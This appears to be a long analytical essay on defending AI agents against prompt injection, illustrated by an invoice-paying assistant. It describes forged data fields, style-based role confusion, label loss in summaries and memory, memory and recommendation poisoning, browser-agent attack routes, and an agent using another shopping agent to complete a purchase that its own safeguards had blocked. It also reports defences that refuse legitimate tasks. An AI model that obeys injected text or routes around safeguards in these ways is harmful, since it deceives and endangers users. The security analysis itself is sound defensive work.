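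If Maya's assistant asks only "Pay 4,200 euros to your supplier?", she has good reason to agree, because the question leaves out the changed account number and its source. OpenAI recommends showing approvers the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The assistant also needs a source label to tell her that the number came from an outside email, so good approval requests depend partly on the labels that supporters of this view hope to do without.

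The software must also verify that the approval came from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge the user's click and make the assistant read their mail, documents and calendar.

### What the limits take away

Supporters of the other defences object that these limits remove much of an agent's usefulness. Maya's restricted assistant can't add a new supplier, accept changed bank details or arrange payment by instalments, even when she wants it to. Paying invoices also requires all three of Meta's properties, because the agent must read outside documents, access the company's account and send money, so the Rule of Two still relies on human approval. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as background tasks where stopping for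 a person is disruptive or ineffective, and is looking at automatic checks for them.

Users also work around limits that slow them down. OpenAI warns that too much friction can push people towards tools with less oversight. Anthropic reports that a quarter of its customers' interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a request. Limits in a bank's payment system would be harder for Maya's colleagues to switch off.

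Those who favour automatic checks argue that they provide more safety with less loss of usefulness. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack than 720 different scenarios would be.

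Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission requests but notes that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and still prefers agents without access to anything they could use to do harm. Later in August 2026, he discussed a case in which auto mode let a malicious program start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it. He agreed with the researcher who reported it that, where attackers may be present, the only safe place to run an agent is a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted network access.

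A sandbox suits a programming agent better than a payment agent, because code can stay in the sandbox until someone reviews it, while paying an invoice requires sending money out of the company. Maya's company can limit the agent's authority for suppliers it already knows. For a new supplier, someone has to act on outside information, and if the agent isn't allowed to, Maya must check the account herself.

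## Do source labels survive forgery, summaries and memory?

To check a new account, Maya needs to know where its number came from. Models trained to rank their sources, labels in code and signed records all depend on this kind of information, and they work only if it is still accurate when the agent acts. An attacker can forge a source label, a model can ignore it, and an assistant can lose it when it takes notes.

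### Forged labels inside the data

Software usually gives a model an email as a set of named fields, such as sender, subject and body. When a stranger sends an email, the mail system fills in the sender field, so an agent has some reason to trust it, but the stranger writes the body. Only punctuation separates the fields.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed that an attacker can write body text that a model mistakes for another field, or for a second email from somebody else. The researchers, from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft, call this agent data injection. They divide what the model reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted data, and the model responds almost as if A were trusted:

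LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

Here the agent keeps doing what its user asked but relies on false facts, whereas in an ordinary injection the model would treat A as part of I. Maya's planning agent might read the stranger's message as two emails, the second apparently sent from the supplier's usual address and announcing a new bank account.

Models make this mistake because they read punctuation loosely, whereas a conventional program follows the punctuation rules exactly. With GPT-5.2, imitations that broke the rules of JSON, a common data format, still succeeded in 36 to 43 percent of trials. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the success rate was 31 to 43 percent on JSON and 33 to 100 percent on web pages. Newer models, which may read structure more carefully, have since replaced several of these.

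The attack also worked on real products. In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, a planted product review made the agent press "Buy Now" while trying to open more reviews. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the stranger's command. A forged record of an earlier check also led these three programming agents to accept malicious code they had not reviewed.

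Asking users for permission gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked to click without saying which button, and the programming agents justified their requests with the forged facts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team knew of no released or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of attackers using the technique.

Choi and colleagues then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2 with different defences. They also ran 935 of the benchmark's older attacks, which contain instructions. The older attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time when the model had only its own training to protect it, and at most 0.7 percent of the time with any added defence.

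| Defence | Data injections that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own training only | 49.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected instructions | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before it reads | 40.7 |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7 |
| CaMeL without data policies | 25.0 |
| CaMeL with data policies | 23.1 |
| Progent, which derives the permitted tool calls from the request | 22.2 |
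| CaMeL with policies and strict tracking | 0 |

AlignmentCheck missed most of the attacks because the actions appeared to serve the user's request. It flagged 14 of the 108 and gave the right reason for only one of them.

Random tags add the least overhead of the defences that helped. While the agent is running, the software adds an unpredictable code to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. The agent completed 83.3 percent of legitimate tasks with the tags, compared with 86.5 percent without them. But the tags could not stop an attacker from adding a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted the "Buy Now" attack because it already gave page elements random names.

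Marks in the text are the most vulnerable to this kind of forgery. A label in code survives if it covers everything the tool returned and stays with every value a model extracts. The account number then stays labelled "from an outside email", whoever the model thinks sent it. In CaMeL's ordinary version, a programming error dropped the label during extraction. A signed record is only as reliable as its origin field, so software should copy the sender directly from the mail system.

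### Labels the model ignores

The mail-reading agent may receive the stranger's request with an accurate source label and still treat it as Maya's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds.

To test this, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They placed each passage of ordinary web text in five different role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained the probes to identify the tag. Because the text was the same in every role, the probes could learn only how the tags affected the model's internal state.

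The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. The probe gave the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning, and 83 percent after they removed all the tags. When they tagged the whole conversation as user text, the probability of "reasoning" was still 85 percent and that of "user" was 2 percent. In a larger test on four models, text in a user's style inside the tags for tool results still scored 76 to 88 percent as "user" and never more than 20 percent as "tool".

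Style also affected what the models did. Ye and colleagues used false reasoning that imitated a model's own to get the model to comply with harmful requests. Rewording the reasoning in a different style, without changing the argument, cut the attack success rate from 61 to 10 percent. In a separate test, they put the same command to leak a file into web pages 1,000 times, varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text to 70 percent in the group where it rated the command most like user text.

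The rewording experiment is good evidence that style matters, because the researchers tried to hold everything else constant. The leak experiment found only a correlation, though it persisted when they controlled for what each page claimed about the command's source. They used the probes on only four models, none among the largest.

Ye and colleagues also think that models resist familiar injections because they have memorised what attacks look like, not because they recognise the source. GPT-5.2 resisted AgentDojo's old attacks but not the new data injections. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because telling an instruction from data is a different task from telling two kinds of data apart. It could help to apply the probes to a model with ASIDE's rotated embeddings and see whether the model still recognises a tool result written in Maya's style.

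A label in plain words can fail too. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked 11 models to approve or refuse actions such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note said that the action was authorised but marked this claim as unverified. Five models responded clearly to the mark. The small model Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 percent of risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99 percent when the note included a claim marked as unverified. When told to reject unverified claims, some models distinguished them from verified ones, but others refused legitimate requests or kept approving risky ones.

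This weakness affects every label a model has to interpret, including marks in the text, role tags and a signed record that the agent reads like any other document. It doesn't affect a payment tool whose code checks the label or signed record against a rule. Labels inside the model, such as ASIDE's, may do better than text marks if they still work when the text's style suggests a different source.

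### Origins lost in summaries

The request for automatic payment can lose its origin without any forgery. Maya's assistant might shorten it like this:

| Step | Text | Who seems to want the payments |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | "Please pay our future invoices automatically." | The sender |
| The mail-reading agent reports it | "Supplier asks for automatic payment from now on." | A known supplier |
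| The planning agent summarises its work | "Still to do: set up automatic payment." | Maya |
| The assistant saves a note | "Maya pays this supplier automatically." | Maya, as a lasting preference |

Each line is a plausible short version of the one before it, so anyone who checked the note against the summary would find that they agree.

Hu found that ordinary models dropped the meaning of "unverified" in 10–13 percent of cases when summarising and in 36–90 percent when compressing notes for memory. Hu then connected a summariser, a memory compressor and a model that approved actions. Approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 percent, with the mark intact, to 57–81 percent. The models in this chain were small and dated, but a better summary alone didn't solve the problem. With a summariser that kept the wording 98 percent of the time, approval was still 43–48 percent.

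The agent's software can make the loss of source labels worse. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the software inserted the model's summary as a user message, so everything in the summary, including what the agent had read in documents, carried the user's role tag.

Progent reads the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do. In one test, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocked the transfer. The summary then listed the transfer as unfinished work, so Progent's next policy allowed exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

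Another of their tests closely resembles Maya's changed account number. The user had said which account should receive the rent, but a notice from the attacker stated a different one as fact. When the user asked to pay the rent after compaction, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote the policies and 59 percent when another did. A policy based on the user's own words never allowed it. The summarising models often flagged injected instructions, but rarely flagged a false account number.

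Progent normally writes one policy for a whole session. Fei and colleagues changed it to write a new one for each request, because the agent finished only 12 percent of later tasks with the fixed policy, compared with 68 percent after the change. The results are for this modified version of Progent.

They also proved a limit on any system that sees only text and has no separate record of who wrote it:

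p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

The first two terms are the probabilities that the system accepts a value from a genuine record and from a forged one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of genuine and forged text differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. If the stranger announces a new bank account just as real suppliers do, TV is 0, and the system has to accept both announcements equally often, however good its prompt or model. Injected instructions are easier to catch because genuine invoices rarely contain anything similar.

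Fei and colleagues protect the user's words by keeping them out of the summary. Software attaches an authentication code to each user message on arrival and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. Before Progent writes a policy, the software checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If the check fails, the agent cannot call any tools. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this safeguard, no attacker's action succeeded.

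With this safeguard, every later check would receive Maya's phrase "this week's" word for word. The safeguard can't authenticate the account number on invoice 17, because she relied on the document for that detail. The limit in the proof applies to that number until software authenticates the document's source.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that summaries inherently lose the origin of text because they flatten it, and notes that every long session needs summaries. The loss seems inherent for source marks written in the text. Labels in code can survive if the software stores them outside the summary and attaches them to the summarised text. A signed record survives if the software keeps the original, since a paraphrase has no valid signature.

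### Labels in long-term memory

Labels in code can also disappear when a session ends. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES on documents that an agent saved in one session and retrieved in another. FIDES keeps its labels only while a session is running. In 101 of 110 cases the label was gone by the second session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing a label with each document, and removing certain instructions from outside documents on retrieval, blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can still defeat this method, because the software may save the summary as a new internal document with a clean label.

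*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. A note written by an agent gets the trust level of its least trusted source, however harmless its wording. That level can rise only if several independent trusted parties confirm the note or the user newly authorises a particular action. An automated check of a simplified model found no violation in any of its 3,270 states. This supports the rule, but a program that implements it could still have flaws.

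Here too, software has to record the sources. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes models failing to attribute content correctly when several sources share one context. Watching for successful attacks can't replace these records. In one test in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), only 8.3 percent of attacks succeeded immediately, but the assistant rewrote outside content into a more authoritative form 99 percent of the time.

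### What screening and ranking achieve

An assistant can try to block a false memory before saving it, or give it less weight when searching for an answer. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested both defences on Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories and added three false memories for each question. The false memories were ordinary statements, such as that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20.

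These 360 statements made up 1.2 percent of the memories, but they cut the share of correct answers from 85 to 30 percent. The screening system let all of them through, although it had caught 83 percent of injected instructions in another test. A filter that reads only the text can't check how many playlists somebody has, or which account belongs to Maya's supplier.

When searching, Aegis gives each memory a score:

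score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust + other terms

Ordinary conversation had a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted material had 0. The original weights were a = 0.60 for similarity and b = 0.15 for trust, so an untrusted memory could make up for its lower trust value with extra similarity of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories had 0.32 of extra similarity because they repeated the wording of the questions. Ranking by trust therefore made no measurable difference.

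Karunanidhi changed the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. The table shows how this affected the answers.

| Memories marked untrusted | Correct with trust ranking off (%) | Correct with the higher trust weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The false memories only | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| The false memories and many harmless ones | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| The true answers, with no attack | 85.8 | 4.2 |

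The 70 percent figure makes hiding untrusted memories look better than it is, because none of the harmless ones contained an answer and hiding them also removed distractions. In the last row, the assistant found none of the relevant memories for any question. That case was deliberately extreme, but Maya's office isn't far from it, since every invoice comes from outside. An attacker there could hide a genuine supplier's messages from the assistant without planting a lie, just by getting the software to mark them as untrusted.

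Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the search results for untrusted memories, so that they cannot crowd out trusted ones or disappear. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet. The attacks in the experiment were also simple and did not adapt to the defence. Even so, the experiment shows that an accurate label can have no effect or do great damage, depending on how the software uses it.

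### A poisoned memory that looks like a faulty model

A missing label also misleads anyone who investigates afterwards. Ahad and colleagues placed one false policy document in a memory that three agents shared. The agents then included customer or patient identifiers in reports where data-protection rules prohibited them. In 59 of 65 cases, an agent cited the false policy in its reasoning as its authority.

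The researchers gave 64 of these failures to three automated methods for finding the cause. One attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half to the memory and half to the model, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim that all 64 were attributed to the model is therefore true of only the first method.

Ahad and colleagues also argue that a poisoned memory and a faulty model can produce identical logs. This is a problem if investigators examine only the model, but they can also examine the memory. Temporarily removing one document at a time and rerunning the agents identified the false policy in 21 of 24 usable tests and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

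If Maya's company found unexplained monthly transfers, it might replace the model but keep the memory. The new model would retrieve the same note and set up the transfers again. If the note had been stored with a source label, the company would trace it to the email much sooner.

### When nearly everything is untrusted

Labels that never disappear cause the opposite problem, label creep, because anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text is labelled untrusted too. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's notes draw on outside text, and each new piece of work uses ten notes chosen at random. The chance that all ten are trusted is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. When the assistant saves that work as notes, the trusted share of its notes falls.

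Maya would soon learn almost nothing from the label. If the assistant had noted her own preference for Friday reports after opening an invoice, that preference would be marked untrusted, just like the stranger's request. A rule that blocked untrusted goals would block both.

This caution can also block legitimate work. CaMeL's strict version stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' test, but completed only 36.5 percent of legitimate tasks. Hu found that the three models at the end of the chain refused 47, 57 and 100 percent of legitimate requests when the "unverified" mark stayed in place, and none after the chain had removed it.

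More precise labels would reduce the spread. Because the record for invoice 17 names separate sources for the goal and the account number, one untrusted value doesn't make the whole task untrusted. Fei and colleagues' copied messages also keep Maya's words from picking up the labels of whatever the agent reads later. But when a model writes a goal and its details together, software has to mark the whole output as untrusted or trust the model to separate the sources, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

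### An experiment on the origin of goals

A direct test would measure how often a system can identify where a goal came from after several summaries and hand-offs. Researchers could plant goals from the user, a familiar supplier, a stranger and another agent. The wording should be the same for every source, so that the system can't guess the origin from style. The goals would then pass through one, three, five or ten steps, including compaction, storage in memory and transfer to another agent. Finally, the system would name the source of each goal and decide whether to act on the goal.

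Researchers should run this test on text marks, labels in code and signed records, using the same models and tasks for each. Some runs should include forged senders. The researchers would count the strangers' goals that the system attributed to the user and the user's goals that it attributed to a stranger. They would also report the share of legitimate tasks completed.

In Hu's figures, the best memory compressor kept the meaning of the mark in 64 percent of notes. If losses were independent, a text mark's meaning might survive three such steps in only about 26 percent of notes (0.64³). Labels in code and signed records should survive much more often, provided the software carries them through every step. It will be harder for them to keep Maya's goals distinct from the stranger's after ten steps while still letting the assistant pay the invoices.

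## Is the user's explicit request enough to go by?

Even a system that could always tell Maya's goals from a stranger's would need her goals to be clear enough to act on. "Pay this week's supplier invoices" leaves out much of what an agent needs to know before it can pay anybody. Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions in another person's document. In other cases, the software attributes to the user a request that somebody else wrote.

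### What Maya's request leaves out

Maya didn't say which accounts to pay, how much is too much or what to do about a disputed bill. The agent has to work these things out, so most of the goals it acts on are agent-derived even when nobody interferes.

| Missing detail | Where the agent could look | Who can influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which account to pay | The supplier records or the invoice | Staff, or whoever sent the invoice |
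| The largest acceptable amount | The purchase order | Staff |
| Whether to pay a disputed bill | Earlier emails about the dispute | Maya, the supplier and anyone else who writes in |
| Whether "this week's" means received or due this week | Earlier payments | Mostly Maya |

Giving Maya's own words priority can't protect what her request leaves unstated. An email claiming that the company has settled the dispute doesn't contradict her request, and the agent may treat the claim as useful information.

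*AutoDojo* (2026) measured how attack success varied with how fully the user specified the task. When the request was fully specified, attack success never exceeded 25.4 percent in the GitHub tasks or 15.3 percent in the shopping tasks with any defence. When the user left the choice of action open, it reached 77.8 percent in both. These are the worst results across many combinations of attack and defence, so the typical gap may be smaller. The pattern didn't hold for a third set of tasks, everyday errands, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded more than 66 percent of the time however precise the request was. The agent made much the same tool calls in all the errands, so *AutoDojo* suggests that it met about as many injections in each.

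OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of the Atlas browser not to tell the agent to go through their email and do whatever is necessary. It adds that narrower requests make attacks harder but don't remove the risk. In one of its demonstrations, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

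### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also depart from a request when no text it reads is deceptive. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also known as TAI3, tested for such mistakes in agents that used 80 software functions for finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The researchers divided the possible inputs to each function into classes, such as valid dates, impossible dates and missing dates. For each class, a language model wrote a simple request and then reworded it without changing its meaning. A smaller model picked the wordings most likely to cause a mistake, and the researchers tried up to five of them on the agent.

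The table gives their smart-lock examples, which come from GPT-4o-mini, and the results for three models in all five fields.

| Request | What the agent should do | What it did with the smart lock | Classes with at least one error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and possible | Carry it out | Gave a guest access on a date that doesn't exist | 51–83 |
| Impossible with this function | Refuse or warn the user | Gave permanent access when the user wanted weekly visits | 46–85 |
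| Missing a necessary detail | Ask | Gave access for a whole day when the user said only "tomorrow" | 51–82 |

The last column gives the share of classes in which at least one of five tries failed, which can be higher than the failure rate per try. If each try had the same independent chance of failing, 60 percent in this column would mean about 17 percent per try. The rate would probably be lower still for ordinary requests, because Feng and colleagues chose wordings they expected to fail. The three models were also small, and the stronger commercial models the researchers tested made fewer errors.

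The permanent access is the most worrying of the three mistakes for Maya. She might ask for a monthly instalment until December, and an agent whose payment tool has no field for an end date might set up a transfer that never stops. The result would look like the stranger's planted goal, but a source label would correctly trace it to Maya. Longer instructions wouldn't prevent all such mistakes, because clear requests produced errors in about as many classes as vague ones.

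### Requests that hand authority to a document

Suppose Maya's colleague Ben emails her a to-do list, and she tells the assistant to carry it out. Her request is explicit, but every task is in Ben's email, so an assistant banned from following outside instructions could do none of them. If her request gives the whole email her authority, anything Ben copied into it from elsewhere gets that authority too. For example, Ben may have copied "set up automatic payment for the new toner supplier" from the stranger's message without much thought.

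Older benchmarks contain few tasks like this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark from which *AutoDojo* drew the results above, reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by ignoring all outside instructions. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require the agent to replan and to follow at least one outside instruction. For example, a shop may require a verification code that it has just emailed, or the user may tell the agent to follow a colleague's emailed instructions for updating some code.

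Li and colleagues tested ten defences on these tasks. The table shows most of the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 27.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter | 60.0 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard, a stricter filter | 10.0 | 1.7 |
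| Choosing the tools before the agent starts | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can approve changes | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, because it writes its program before reading the instructions it needs. Choosing the tools in advance had not reduced utility in Shavit's AgentDojo comparison, but here it removed tools that looked irrelevant to the original request and turned out to be essential. Progent's small permission mistakes added up over a long task until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

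During attacks, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the share of completed tasks from 60 to 21 percent, although it looks harmless in the table. When this filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the part the agent needs. An attacker who could add one suspicious line to Ben's email could stop Maya's assistant from doing anything on the list.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to follow the user rather than the data, had the best combination of task completion and resistance to attacks. It completed 55 percent of tasks, and 9 percent of attacks succeeded. This result gives some support to training models to rank their sources. However, the original Llama completed only 10 percent of the tasks, so the training must have changed more than the model's resistance to injections.

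These figures don't predict how much work the defences would block in an ordinary office, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that depend on outside instructions. Each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. It's also debatable whether an agent should follow every instruction that the benchmark treats as helpful. In one scenario, a friend emails a request for a light bulb and includes the password to her shopping account, and many users would want an agent to stop at that point.

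The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. The benchmark therefore measures what each defence allows an agent to do alone. An agent that showed Ben's list to Maya and waited for her approval might complete far more tasks than the table shows.

A record of Maya's delegation could also limit it to the tasks in this one email from Ben, for today, and exclude any new payment arrangement. Each task would still carry Ben's email as its source. The agent could then move a meeting without asking Maya, but would have to ask her about the toner supplier. PRUDENTIA's single approval for a ten-item list works similarly, but approving a whole list also approves any item an attacker has added.

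The agent also has to know who could have written each part of a document. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's own controls deserves more trust than one in a customer review on the same page. The label "from a web page" doesn't capture that difference. In AgentDyn, attackers can write only in places normally open to outsiders, such as advertisements.

### Other people's words under the user's name

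Many assistants accept links that fill in a prompt. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the user's own assistant with a request already entered that the user didn't write. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies were adding a second request to these links, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Its researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. They call the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

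Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and free tools for building such buttons were available. The researchers counted attempts but give no success rate. They say the effect varied between assistants and over time.

Microsoft says that it filters known forms of injection in Copilot, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete stored memories. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. This separation helps only if Copilot treats a prompt from a link as outside content, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it does. A simple precaution would be to show the filled-in prompt and wait for the user to send it, though some users would send it unread out of habit.

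The address bar of OpenAI's Atlas browser posed a similar problem, because it accepts both web addresses and requests to the assistant. Jordà (2025) reported in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* that when text resembling an address failed to open as one, Atlas could treat it as a request from the user. Futurism's *Barred Out* explains that the user has to paste the text into the bar, so hidden text on a page isn't enough. Jordà's demonstration only made the agent open the website of his security firm, NeuralTrust. Deleting a user's files was a hypothetical example. The firm published the finding the same day it made the discovery, so OpenAI had no time to respond beforehand.

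Jordà proposes that users choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", and that the software never switch between them by itself. He would also mark text as typed by the user or extracted from an address. Pasted text would need its own mark, and the software couldn't simply reject it, because people often paste requests they mean, such as one a colleague wrote for them.

Two other routes led into the user's channel in the browser's first week. Fortune (2025) described a demonstration in which buttons with a hidden copy command placed text on the clipboard. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) reported that a malicious page could make a logged-in user's browser send a forged request to ChatGPT, which then stored the attacker's instruction in its memory. Paz withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't check the claim from his account. Websites have defended against such forged requests for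 many years, and the remedy doesn't require a better language model.

OpenAI has announced a fix for only part of this. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent has used a clipboard separate from the user's since 28 October 2025. The notes run to March 2026 and list no change to how the address bar distinguishes addresses from requests. They also state that the agent can't write to ChatGPT's memory, but the forged request didn't come from the agent. A security update in December 2025 brought a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, and Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened the browser again in 2026. The company may have closed the address-bar route without announcing it.

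A request labelled as the user's can also come from another agent. Gulf News reports an experiment by the security firm Zenity in which Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon customer. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from buying it. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. They didn't need to inject any text, presumably because the request came from the customer's account.

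No defence that puts the user first can correct a false "user" label by itself. A trained model would give the text high authority, CaMeL would plan from it, and a checker would find that the resulting action matched the request. A signed record would also be valid if Maya's software signed whatever arrived in her prompt box. A limit in the payment system would still hold, but the other defences need a correct label, so the software has to record whether each request was typed, pasted, or supplied by a link or another program before they start.

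### Agents that start without a request

Maya's company might configure the assistant to start whenever an invoice arrives. Maya would then make no request that week to compare the assistant's actions with, and the stranger's email would both start the task and supply the details.

The nearest substitute is the company's standing instruction, such as "process incoming invoices". Copty and colleagues' Intent Profile is a more detailed version, and it can set firm limits on what the agent may do. But somebody wrote it months ago for all suppliers, so it can't include Maya's dispute over one bill this week or her decision to stop using a supplier.

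An agent can also suggest work instead of starting it. Atlas suggests what a user might do next, including automating routine tasks, based partly on what it remembers of the user's browsing. OpenAI added more such suggestions to the toolbar in February 2026. The user can refuse a suggestion, but suggestions make it less clear what counts as an explicit request. If a web page influences a suggestion and Maya accepts it with a click, she has confirmed a goal that began with somebody else. The record should include both her confirmation and the page as the source.

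For invoices, the company could let the assistant prepare a payment list on its own and have Maya release the payments. This would be less convenient for her, since payments would be delayed whenever she was away, but no money would move without an explicit request.

### When Maya and her company disagree

Maya may lack the authority to make a request even if it is clear, complete and authentic. Suppose the company requires a phone call before anyone pays a new account, and Maya tells the assistant to skip it. Under the model developers' written rules, the operator's restriction outranks her instruction. A checker that compared the payment only with her request would approve it without the call.

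Software can handle this case by allowing only what both the company and Maya permit. She could then narrow the company's limits, for example to invoices under 1,000 euros, but she couldn't widen them. This also protects the company if someone else gains control of her account.

The same rule doesn't help when the operator adds a goal. A software vendor that runs the assistant might instruct it to offer the vendor's loans whenever an invoice is large. That instruction comes from an authorised source, so its label would be trusted, and a model that ranks operators above users would follow it. Comparing the instruction with Maya's request would at least show that she hadn't asked for a loan. One compromise is to let operators remove options freely but require the user to confirm any added goal that costs her money. Operators may resist this, and users would have to know that the instruction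 exists.

### Asking, inferring and restricting

Defences differ in how they handle details that a request leaves out. Those that rely on labels in code or signed records ask the user when no trusted source supplies the answer. Trained models and alignment checkers infer the request's limits from context. Defences that aim to limit damage restrict the task so that fewer details are left open.

| Approach | What happens to a disputed bill | Main cost |
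|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks Maya whether to pay it | Work stops while she is away, and she may stop reading the questions |
| Infer | The agent reads the correspondence and decides | It may guess wrongly, and an attacker can write to the correspondence |
| Restrict | The agent can't pay disputed bills | Staff have to handle every dispute themselves |

The evidence for inferring what the user wants is mixed. In Zhu and Wang's pilot, models usually recognised the kind of action a user wanted but often got its limits wrong. Restricting the agent is more predictable, but the AgentDyn results suggest that a model that sets the restrictions at the start can easily remove something the task will need.

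An agent could use all three approaches and choose between them by comparing costs. It should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its own answer is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. With a 5 percent chance that a new account number is false, the expected loss on invoice 17 is 0.05 × 4,200, or 210 euros, which is worth a phone call. If the agent is unsure how Maya likes her report laid out, a wrong guess costs her a minute and the agent should simply guess.

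The stranger can write an explanation that lowers the agent's estimate of p, so for payments, ordinary code should set p from the supplier records. The downside of asking, c, also varies, because each extra question makes Maya a little less likely to read the next one carefully.

### How often an agent must ask

None of these experiments shows how many questions an agent needs to ask. Feng and colleagues counted a failure to ask as an error but didn't measure unnecessary questions. AgentDyn discouraged agents from asking questions at all. Kolluri and colleagues counted the decisions that a security policy sent to a person, but not questions about what the user meant.

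To measure this directly, researchers would start with several hundred real office requests and the records an agent could consult. For each request, they would list the details the agent had to settle, and the requester would write down the right answers without showing them to the agent. The agent would do the work several times, with a different threshold for asking questions each time, and some runs would include planted answers in emails or documents. The researchers would report how many questions the agent asked per task, how many of those it could have answered from trusted records, and how many serious mistakes it made without asking.

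Two colleagues who know the work well should also try to fill in the missing details from the same records. Where they disagree with the requester or with each other, the records probably don't contain the answer, and even a better model would have to guess. The number of such details is a rough minimum for how many questions an agent must ask to avoid guessing. If a typical request leaves 20 details open and informed colleagues can't settle 5 percent of them, the minimum is about one question per task, or fewer if some of those details are too trivial to matter.

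## Do the defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

An agent still reads documents that an attacker may have written, however well it chooses its questions. Researchers usually test its defences with attacks written before those defences existed. But the stranger who emails Maya's company can practise on a copy of her assistant first and adapt the attack to its defences.

### What each kind of test measures

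A fixed set of attacks, such as AgentDojo's, measures how well a defence resists those particular texts. The defence's developers may have tuned it on similar texts, and the model may recognise the attacks from public examples. Either can bring the attack success rate close to zero without making a new attack much harder to write. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but a program that searched for better wording found a working attack in 75 percent of scenarios.

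An adaptive attack tests whether someone who has studied the defence can get past it in a given number of tries. Success proves that the defence has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly. Human red teams, people who try to break a system with its owner's permission, often find attacks that programs miss, but their results depend on their skill and how long they try.

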